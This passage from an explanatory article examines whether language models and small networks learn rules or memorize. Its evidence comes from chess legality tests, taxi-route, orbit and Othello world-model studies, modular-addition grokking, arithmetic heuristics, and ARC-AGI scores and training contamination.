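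### Three sets of 500 positions

The researchers built three sets of 500 positions each:

- **Opening positions** each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players, kept by the chess website Lichess. The researchers searched outward from the starting position, so all of these come from early in a game.
- **Random-move positions** come from playing ten random legal moves for each side. None is in the database, but nearly all the pieces are still on the board and much of the layout looks like an opening.
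- **Scattered positions** have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The researchers threw out positions that break the rules and those where the game is already over.

Each prompt gave the position in a standard notation called FEN, which lists the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, "3p4" is a row with three empty squares, a black pawn and four empty squares. The model had to name the best move first and then justify it in at most three sentences, so writing the justification could not help it choose the move.

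The chess program Stockfish then judged each move in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. If $E_{\text{before}}$ and $E_{\text{after}}$ are Stockfish's evaluations from the moving player's side before and after the move, the centipawn loss is

$$\ell = \min\bigl(\max(0,\; E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}),\; 1000\bigr)$$

A move with a loss below 10 is practically as good as Stockfish's own choice, and a move with a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move scores 1,000, the same as being checkmated, because it loses the game under the researchers' rules.

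This penalty makes up most of some averages. On scattered positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave illegal moves 65% of the time, and its legal moves lost 537 centipawns on average. Its overall average was therefore $0.65 \times 1000 + 0.35 \times 537 \approx 838$, with more than three quarters of that coming from illegal moves. A player who picks legal moves at random never incurs the penalty, and did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on all three sets and better than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on every set except openings.

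### Illegal moves

The table shows the percentage of positions in which each model failed to give a legal move. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they wrote little or nothing before choosing a move.

| Model | Openings | Random moves | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
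| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |

Pleiss and colleagues swap Gemini's and Claude's rates in their main discussion. The table follows their appendix, because its count of Claude's cut-off answers fits only that assignment of rates. They had limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens. On 200 of the 500 scattered positions, Claude started writing out its reasoning, against the instructions, and reached the limit. This happened on one random-move position and no openings. Without the cut-off answers, Claude's illegal-move rate on scattered positions was 54.3%, close to Gemini's, although the remaining 300 positions may not be typical.

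The legality of the moves is the strongest evidence in the experiment. A good move may be harder for anyone to find on a strange board, but a knight moves the same way on every board, and checking whether a move is legal takes a limited number of steps and no judgment. Someone who knows the rules should be slower on unfamiliar positions but just as accurate. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices detected checks on a board that used either the usual piece symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed people down, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time with either notation. That task was much simpler than naming a legal move from a line of FEN, so it is only a rough substitute for a human baseline.

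The same rules are harder to apply in some positions than in others. When a player's king is under attack, or in check, any move that leaves it under attack is illegal. The player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions, compared with 0.4% of the openings. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in scattered positions were made when the player was in check.

In one of these positions, White was in check, and Stockfish moved the king to safety. GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn instead, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried a knight capture that left the king in check. These errors fit a proxy for legality: moving a piece the way it usually moves, without considering whether the king is in check. This proxy would rarely fail in the 500 openings, since neither side is in check in 498 of them. But a solver that knew the rule about check and sometimes overlooked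 a distant attacker would make the same errors. Testing the models on checks from ordinary games would help to separate these explanations, because those positions also require a response to check but are more familiar.

Check explains only part of the pattern. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% on random-move boards to 51.7% on scattered ones, and the other models' rates rose too. With moderate reasoning, however, GPT-5 gave illegal moves in 21.9% of the scattered positions with a check but, judging by the reported shares, in only about 0.9% of those without one.

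Some illegal moves may also have been mistakes in writing the move down. The models gave each move in two notations, the usual one (such as Nf3) and one that names the starting and finishing squares (g1f3). On random-move positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave illegal moves about 29% of the time in the usual notation and 21% in the square notation in the same answers, so it had apparently found a legal move in some cases and then written it wrongly. The table uses the usual notation for Gemini and Claude and the square notation for the GPT models. In both notations, every GPT model gave more illegal moves on scattered positions than on any other kind.

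The researchers did not vary the input in this way, so every model had to read the board from FEN. Scattered positions produce unusual FEN strings, which a model may split into unusual tokens, much as with the scrambled competition problems. Pleiss and colleagues reply that a model that needs familiar text is still depending on familiar patterns. This is a fair point about reliability, but a model that misreads the board could still know how every piece moves.

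### Does reasoning widen the gap?

To compare familiar and unfamiliar positions, Pleiss and colleagues define a "generalization gap":

$$R = \frac{\text{average loss on unfamiliar positions}}{\text{average loss on familiar positions}}$$

The paper treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of strong generalization, provided the model plays better than chance on familiar positions. For GPT-5, the ratio between scattered positions and openings rose from about 16 with minimal reasoning to about 25 with moderate reasoning. The paper concludes that reasoning widens the relative gap and that written-out reasoning, in its current form, mainly amplifies memorization.

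In absolute terms, reasoning helped GPT-5 more on scattered positions than on openings. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost 11.72 centipawns per move on openings and 298.81 on scattered positions. These losses were 77.25% and 64.69% lower than with minimal reasoning, so the earlier losses must have been about 51.5 and 846. The loss fell by about 40 centipawns on openings and 547 on scattered positions, which narrowed the difference between the two sets from about 795 centipawns to 287. The ratio still rose because the loss on openings fell by a larger percentage.

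Pleiss and colleagues prefer relative gains because the starting losses were so different. GPT-5 could not have cut its loss by 547 centipawns on openings, where it was losing only 52. But the ratio misleads in the other direction. As a model approaches perfect play on openings, the ratio grows without limit, even if the model also improves greatly on other positions, and a very weak model can score well on it. The next table gives the average loss in centipawns, using only legal moves in the square notation.

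| Model | Openings | Scattered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.22 | 749.05 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.65 | 535.08 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 26.32 | 537.23 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9.29 | 185.84 | 20.0 |

By this ratio, GPT-3.5 generalizes best, although it had the highest loss on both sets. Reasoning barely changes GPT-5's ratio here. The gap appeared to widen because of the penalty for illegal moves, since reasoning eliminated all of them on openings but not all of them on scattered positions. The averages for the two reasoning levels cover different positions, because GPT-5 gave legal moves on 88% of scattered boards with moderate reasoning and only 35% with minimal reasoning. The additional boards were probably harder, so the table may understate how much reasoning helped on scattered positions.

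The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a useful comparison because it played no illegal moves. It combines a neural network, which learned by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations, and the researchers gave it two seconds per position. Its average loss on the three sets ranged from 3.91 to 53.72, a ratio of nearly 14. The low figure almost certainly belongs to the openings, where the losses also varied very little, and the high one to the scattered positions, though Pleiss and colleagues do not name the two sets when they give this range.

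If so, a system that follows the rules perfectly has nearly the same ratio as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which broke the rules on most scattered boards. So a ratio of 14 or 16 can't show that a model doesn't know the rules. Scattered positions may simply make mistakes more damaging, but Lc0's network may also have trouble with such positions because it learned from games that began normally. Its ratio is therefore not a clean measure of difficulty to subtract from GPT-5's. The losses themselves still differ greatly, with Lc0 losing about 54 centipawns on its worst set and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning losing 299 on scattered positions.

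The paper also reports a better measure, which divides a model's loss on legal moves by the loss from random legal moves in the same set. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as random play on openings. On scattered positions, neither it nor the older GPT models did better than random. The measure adjusts for how much a typical bad move loses, but not for how hard good moves are to find.

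GPT-5's relative improvement with reasoning was greatest on the random-move positions, at 85.3%, although none of them was in the database. If reasoning mainly amplified memory by helping GPT-5 recall known positions, the improvement should have been greatest on the openings. Knowledge of similar positions could still have helped, because random-move boards keep many features of ordinary play.

Pleiss and colleagues also found that each 1,000 reasoning tokens reduced the loss by 22.55% on openings but by only 3.81% on scattered positions. They calculated this by dividing the total improvement by the number of tokens. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a typical opening and 17,000 on a typical scattered position, so even removing its entire loss on scattered positions would have given only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. The measure is therefore much lower for problems that take longer to work out, whether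 or not the solver understands them.

### What the comparison leaves open

The three sets differ in much more than familiarity. Each side's pieces are worth about 39 pawns in the openings and about 25 in the scattered positions, and the number of legal moves varies far more on scattered boards. Pleiss and colleagues accept that their design can't isolate the effect of familiarity, and describe the move-quality results as consistent with unfamiliar positions being harder for everyone. They propose testing people on the same boards and models on rare positions that have as much material and as many legal moves as common ones.

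They collected the GPT answers between August and October 2025 and the others in March 2026, and ran no model above moderate reasoning effort. There appears to be no published repeat at full effort. Such a test is important because GPT-5's illegal moves on scattered positions fell from 65% to 12.4%, and the remaining errors might disappear with more reasoning or persist in positions with a check. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models in whole games and let them request a list of legal moves. Reasoning models did clearly better than the others, but the researchers did not sort the results by how familiar the positions were.

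When researchers train small models only on chess, they know exactly which positions the models have learned from. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained versions of a 25-million-parameter model on positions paired with their best moves, then tested them on puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves. The version trained on 13.3 million other puzzle positions gave legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the version trained on positions from games between chess engines.

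Tang attributes this difference mainly to the kind of position in the training data. But the puzzle set was about 244 times the size of the set of game positions, and training on puzzles covered twenty times as many characters. The weaker version may have had too little training to learn the rules. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of puzzles and game positions and the same amount of training.

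Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) provide the strongest counterevidence in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Their 270-million-parameter chess model used the same type of neural network as language models. It consistently chose legal moves in situations very different from its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, it adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs that search through possible moves.

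So this type of network can learn the rules of chess well enough to apply them on strange boards. The general-purpose models' illegal moves must have a cause more specific than the type of network, such as how much chess they trained on, how they read the board, or how little they wrote before answering. Legal moves alone can't show whether a network keeps track of the whole board, but researchers can look inside the network for a record of the board.

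## Orbits, street maps and sums: whether a model has learned the rule

A network that plays legal chess moves might track the board, or it might rely on many narrower patterns that usually lead to the same moves. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the task or by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the network's activations, such as what is on a given square. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it, so researchers also edit the activations and check whether the output changes to match. Many researchers say a network has a world model if its activations represent the parts of a domain and how they fit together.

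### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network trained only on driving directions would learn the street map. They used records of real taxi rides to generate routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". They trained one model on shortest paths, a second on shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks through the streets.

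All three models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips, and the first found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from each model's activations in more than 90% of cases.

However, valid moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

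So the researchers tested longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes for 6,400 trips. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

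They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen move with another legal one. With no detours, the model trained on shortest paths completed 99% of its routes. It completed 69% when each move had a 1% chance of being randomly replaced, and 8% when that chance was 10%.

The first drop suggests that the model failed on nearly every ride with a detour. The training routes averaged just under 40 moves, and if the test routes were about as long, only about a third of them would have included a detour ($1 - 0.99^{38} \approx 0.32$). The random-walk model was far more robust, completing 74% of routes even when random moves replaced three quarters of its own.

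The random-walk model had more parameters than the shortest-path model and far more training data. But the model trained on altered distances was as large as the random-walk model and about as fragile as the shortest-path model, so size alone can't explain why the random-walk model was less fragile. A likelier explanation is that shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so a model can predict them well without learning where a wrong turn leads, while random walks contain many wrong turns.

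### Inside the taxi model

In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa said the AI was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. They found a pattern of activations for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they could tell at least 90% of the time from these patterns that the taxi was there.

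To test whether the model used the patterns, the researchers stopped the taxi one move from its goal. They then replaced the pattern for its real intersection with the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the goal but in a different direction. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model usually chose the move that would have been right from the substituted intersection. A probe could also recover the streets from the patterns. Given an intersection's pattern and a legal move, it identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time.

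Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to the model losing track of its location on this map. The model stores patterns for thousands of intersections in a small space, so they overlap. Late in a long ride, if the goal is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become stronger, and the model picks a move that is legal somewhere else. The map-drawing test made this error more likely because its trips had a median length of 32 moves, while training rides started 9 moves from their goal.

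When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of test rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with forced detours rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%, so losing track of its position may not be the model's only problem. A narrower network with the same number of layers and about a seventeenth of the parameters reached 77.5% on the detour test without this intervention. Its design comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which also kept test trips within the range of the training trips so that a failure to plan long journeys wouldn't be mistaken for a bad map.

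The original verdict still holds for the models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, and those models almost never completed a ride with frequent detours. All three models would score about equally on a test of ordinary routes, but the random-walk model has a usable map and sometimes applies it incorrectly in unfamiliar conditions, while the shortest-path models seem to have very little map.

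### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

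They then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet. If it already calculated forces to predict positions, a few examples should have been enough. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on thousands of systems, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none was Newton's. The program did find Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

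That comparison favors the simple method, which was given quantities that the network had to infer. One of these, the mass of a light planet, was nearly impossible to infer from the planet's positions because it has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a nonsensical formula. In the test on our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces to the same maximum, which removes the planet's mass from the problem, but the network still did badly.

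The five formulas show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. The network may not have contained five laws of gravity, though, because a formula search can fit noise in the predictions.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no built-in indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, the tokens' internal representations gave only a rough map of space ($R^2 \approx 0.86$), and a network can't calculate $1/r^2$ without accurate distances.

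Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

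The mathematics suggests why. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only $\mathbf{r}_t$ and $\mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ has to compute the last term. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and this gave more accurate predictions. Kepler's ellipse is therefore a good rule for ordinary orbits, but it doesn't predict what happens when a second star passes by.

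Liu and colleagues did not show a network discovering Newton's law unaided. They limited the context to two positions because they knew Newton's equations need no more. Their simulated sun always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the network never had to learn the role of mass. They probed the activations but did not edit them, so their results don't show whether the network used the force it encoded.

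These small networks learned only from coordinates or directions, whereas Newton's law appears many times in the training data of large language models. Vafa and colleagues also gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of planets in five solar systems and a few force values for each system. Most of the models' predictions for the missing values were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models had to recognise the law from ten numbers per system, which is much harder than applying a law they know.

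The taxi paper has somewhat more direct evidence on large models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. GPT-4 is now an old model. The orbit and taxi experiments show that a model can predict almost perfectly without having a usable law or map, but they don't show how often that happens in current large models.

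### Board states in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the whole history of the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on the move lists of 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network received only the names of squares, such as "A4", and never a board or the rules. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained another network on games that began with only three of the four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been repeating memorized games.

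A probe could tell whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a probe of an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network used a simpler code, which recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, could read this with 99.6% accuracy.

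They could also flip a disc in the network's record of the board by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. The edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions, judged against the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had found that similar edits worked even on boards that no legal game could reach. The network had applied the rules to positions that could not have been in its training data, which is strong evidence that it used a model of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout when trained on the game.

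The network can also find legal moves without relying on the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, it often identified the legal moves before it had computed the full board. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough by then, since more of the empty squares are legal moves.

When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks on small new tasks, the networks similarly tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both, which makes sense because their earlier training had only rewarded them for predicting moves. Still, what they had learned about the board carried over to other tasks. A transformer already trained on Othello learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

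The choice of training games mattered as much as the choice of routes had in Manhattan. In the 2024 tests, the network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship set was also less than a hundredth the size of the random set, so its lack of odd positions may be only part of the reason.

### Adding around a clock

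The most complete account of a learned rule comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 7 = 4. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping around at 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and worked out how it solved the rest.

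The network places numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On the 12-hour clock, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The network stores each angle $\alpha$ or $\beta$ as a cosine and a sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7. It then combines them in the way that two standard identities prescribe:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1)\times(-0.5) = -0.5$$

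$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = (-1)\times(-0.87) + 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.87$$

These are the cosine and sine of 120°, the position of 4. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the candidate's angle. The right answer, 4, scores 1. Both 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so their scores are almost equal. The network therefore uses several circles with different spacings. On one circle, each number is 14/113 of a turn beyond the last. An answer that is off by one scores 0.71 on this circle, but an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, because eight steps make almost a full turn. On another circle, the step is 35/113 of a turn, and the answer that is off by eight scores −0.99. Only the right answer scores high on every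 circle, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorized them but got most other sums wrong. Many thousands of passes later, it began to get the other sums right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues removed parts of the calculation at different stages and found that the circular method had been growing gradually since the end of the memorizing phase, even though the improvement looked sudden.

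Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes the network's weights towards smaller values. Memorizing thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than a single method that solves them all, so weight decay favours the method once it has started to form. Accuracy on new sums jumped only near the end, when the memorized answers had faded and no longer interfered. For a long time before that, the test score understated how much of the rule the network had learned.

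This counts as understanding in the functional sense, within a narrow domain. Every number from 0 to 112 appeared in training, so the unfamiliar sums only paired those numbers in new ways.

### Sums in large language models

Large language models do arithmetic less neatly, by combining many simple rules of thumb. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied several models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3, as they answered short arithmetic questions without writing out any steps. A small share of the models' neurons, the individual units of the network, accounted for most of their performance, and many of those neurons followed one such rule. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might raise the likelihood of every answer between 150 and 180, and another that of every answer ending in 8. Each narrows the choice only a little, but many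 such neurons together make 158 the most likely answer.

When the researchers disabled the neurons for one kind of heuristic, accuracy fell most on the questions where that heuristic applied. They also examined versions of one model saved during its training and found that heuristics were the main source of its accuracy from early on. They saw no late switch to a single general method like the one in the modular-addition network.

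Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36 + 59". One path in the network estimates that the total is near 92. Another gives the last digit, 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The two combine to give 95. The model had learned something more general than a list of sums, because the part that handles 6 and 9 was also active in text that wasn't obviously about arithmetic, such as a journal reference where the year of publication followed from the volume number.

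When Anthropic asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Its training text contains many explanations of that method but none of what happens inside the network, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it found the answer. Written working is better evidence when it comes before the answer, because the model can then read each digit as it works out the next one.

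These two paths are enough for exact addition if the estimate narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers and the last digit is right. For example, if the total is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. The last-digit path is correct arithmetic, and a rough estimate is a sensible thing to combine it with, so a collection of heuristics like this might amount to understanding.

Whether a method counts as a set of heuristics or a rule also depends on how closely one looks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied some of the same models as Nikankin and colleagues. They found that the models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them much as the modular-addition network does. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 8 could be part of such a method.

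For the functional definition, it matters which changes the combination can handle. Longer numbers need a more precise estimate, so accuracy should fall as the numbers grow unless the model writes out its steps. A new number base is harder still, because a path that has learned base-10 endings will often give the wrong last digit. This would explain GPT-4's trouble with base 9 if it adds this way, but nobody outside OpenAI can trace its calculations. A model with these heuristics understands short base-10 sums fairly well, but understands place value in general much less well.

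### Linear representations and new learning

Most of what a language model knows is facts, which have no underlying algorithm to learn. The way a model represents those facts could still affect what else it can do with them. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* by building new facts on top of old ones.

Researchers took a relation that a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on statements that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel is a crab, without mentioning continents. Then they asked for the emblem of a place left out of the fine-tuning, such as Munich. The model could get this right only by using something that Paris and Munich share.

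Before fine-tuning, the researchers had measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's representation of each place. Across 70 relations, this measure predicted how well the new facts generalized, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, so a model can state a set of facts correctly and still be unable to build on them.

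Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often each subject occurs in a large open collection of training text, because a model may both represent common subjects more clearly and learn about them more easily. The correlation was still 0.85 to 0.91. It fell to between 0.70 and 0.82 when they also controlled for the model's recall of the original facts, the number of possible answers and the number of training examples. The linear measure therefore accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the variation that these four factors leave unexplained.

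However, the frequency control is incomplete, because it counts how often "Munich" occurs, not how often it occurs together with "Europe". The second count is closer to what predicted factual accuracy in Kandpal and colleagues' earlier study. For most of the models, the collection is also only a stand-in for the real training text. Similarity to the training data could therefore still partly explain why some relations are linear and others aren't.

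The design also made some correlation likely. The probe learns to sort places by continent from the model's activations, and fine-tuning teaches the model to sort the same places into the same groups under new names. If the activations already separate the groups, both tasks are easy. But fine-tuning changes every weight and could have learned groupings that a linear probe can't, so the closeness of the match is still informative.

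The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. When a fine-tuned model chose a wrong label, the researchers translated it back into the original answer, so "zebra" for Munich became Asia. Of these wrong answers, 21.5% were among the probe's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. Most of the errors therefore had some other source. The researchers did not make any relation more or less linear to see whether generalization would change, so the study shows that linearity predicts generalization well, but not that it causes it.

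## Puzzles and research problems written to be new

In 2026, the leading language models did very well on unpublished puzzles and solved some mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that models succeed only on problems similar to their training data. But a new problem can still resemble old ones, and researchers disagree about how much of the models' success depends on that resemblance.

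### Learning a rule from a few examples

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can raise that skill with more training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that each follow a different rule.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the format in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a made-up puzzle with an easy rule:

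- A red bar of three cells lies above a blue rectangle of six. Only the rectangle remains in the second grid.
- A blue bar of two cells lies above a green cross of five. Only the cross remains.
- A grey L-shape of seven cells lies above a green square of four. Only the L-shape remains.

After the first pair, the rule could be to keep the blue shape, the lower shape or the largest shape. The blue bar disappears in the second pair, which rules out colour, and the lower shape disappears in the third, which rules out position. If the new grid has a red ring of eight cells above a blue bar of five, the answer is the ring alone because it is larger, even though the only red shape in the examples disappeared. Three examples are far too few to learn the rule statistically, so the solver has to think of possible rules and test them.

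Base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, but reasoning models had improved rapidly since late 2024. The Foundation introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, according to the results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its newest model.

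### Training on similar puzzles

The Foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scoring private, so a model can't memorise their answers. But it believes developers have, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. With millions of such puzzles, a private one would usually be similar to one in the training data.

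Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code. So Gemini had almost certainly learned from ARC material. But the public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model could learn the code from them without training on millions of copies. The colours don't show how much of Gemini's score depended on such training.

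Small specialised models show how far practice on similar puzzles can go. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network that the company trained from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that an even smaller network, with 7 million parameters, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. These networks had no general knowledge to draw on, so their success must come from practice on similar puzzles. But each puzzle has its own rule, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers.

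### Unseen and unfamiliar

A test item can be called new because it is unseen, meaning that neither it nor its answer was in the training data, or because it is unfamiliar, meaning that the training data contained little of its kind. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) separated the two by testing forecasting models, which learn from many series of numbers and predict how another series will continue. The same problem arises with language models.

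The researchers tested six pretrained forecasting models and seven other methods on data from 2026. The pretrained models were all released earlier, so they could not have memorised the figures they had to predict. These models did clearly best on five of the seven groups of data. A simple statistical method ranked first on electricity, and no method stood out on exchange rates.

The largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Wikipedia visits up to late 2023 made up most of the training data for one family of models, TimesFM. The 2026 figures were not in the training data, but they were the same kind of data.

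To check whether Wikipedia visits are just easy for any pretrained model to forecast, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against each other on the same series. TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places better than another family, Chronos, on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places better on everything else. The difficulty of the series can't explain this difference, because both families forecast the same ones. The effect is modest, though, and comes from one family of models and one kind of data. TimesFM may also suit Wikipedia visits for some other reason.

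A private ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is unseen in the same way as the 2026 Wikipedia figures, but it would still be familiar to a model trained on millions of similar puzzles. A score of 95.0% would then show that the model can find new rules within a familiar kind of puzzle, which is more than recall but less than Chollet set out to measure.

### Games without instructions

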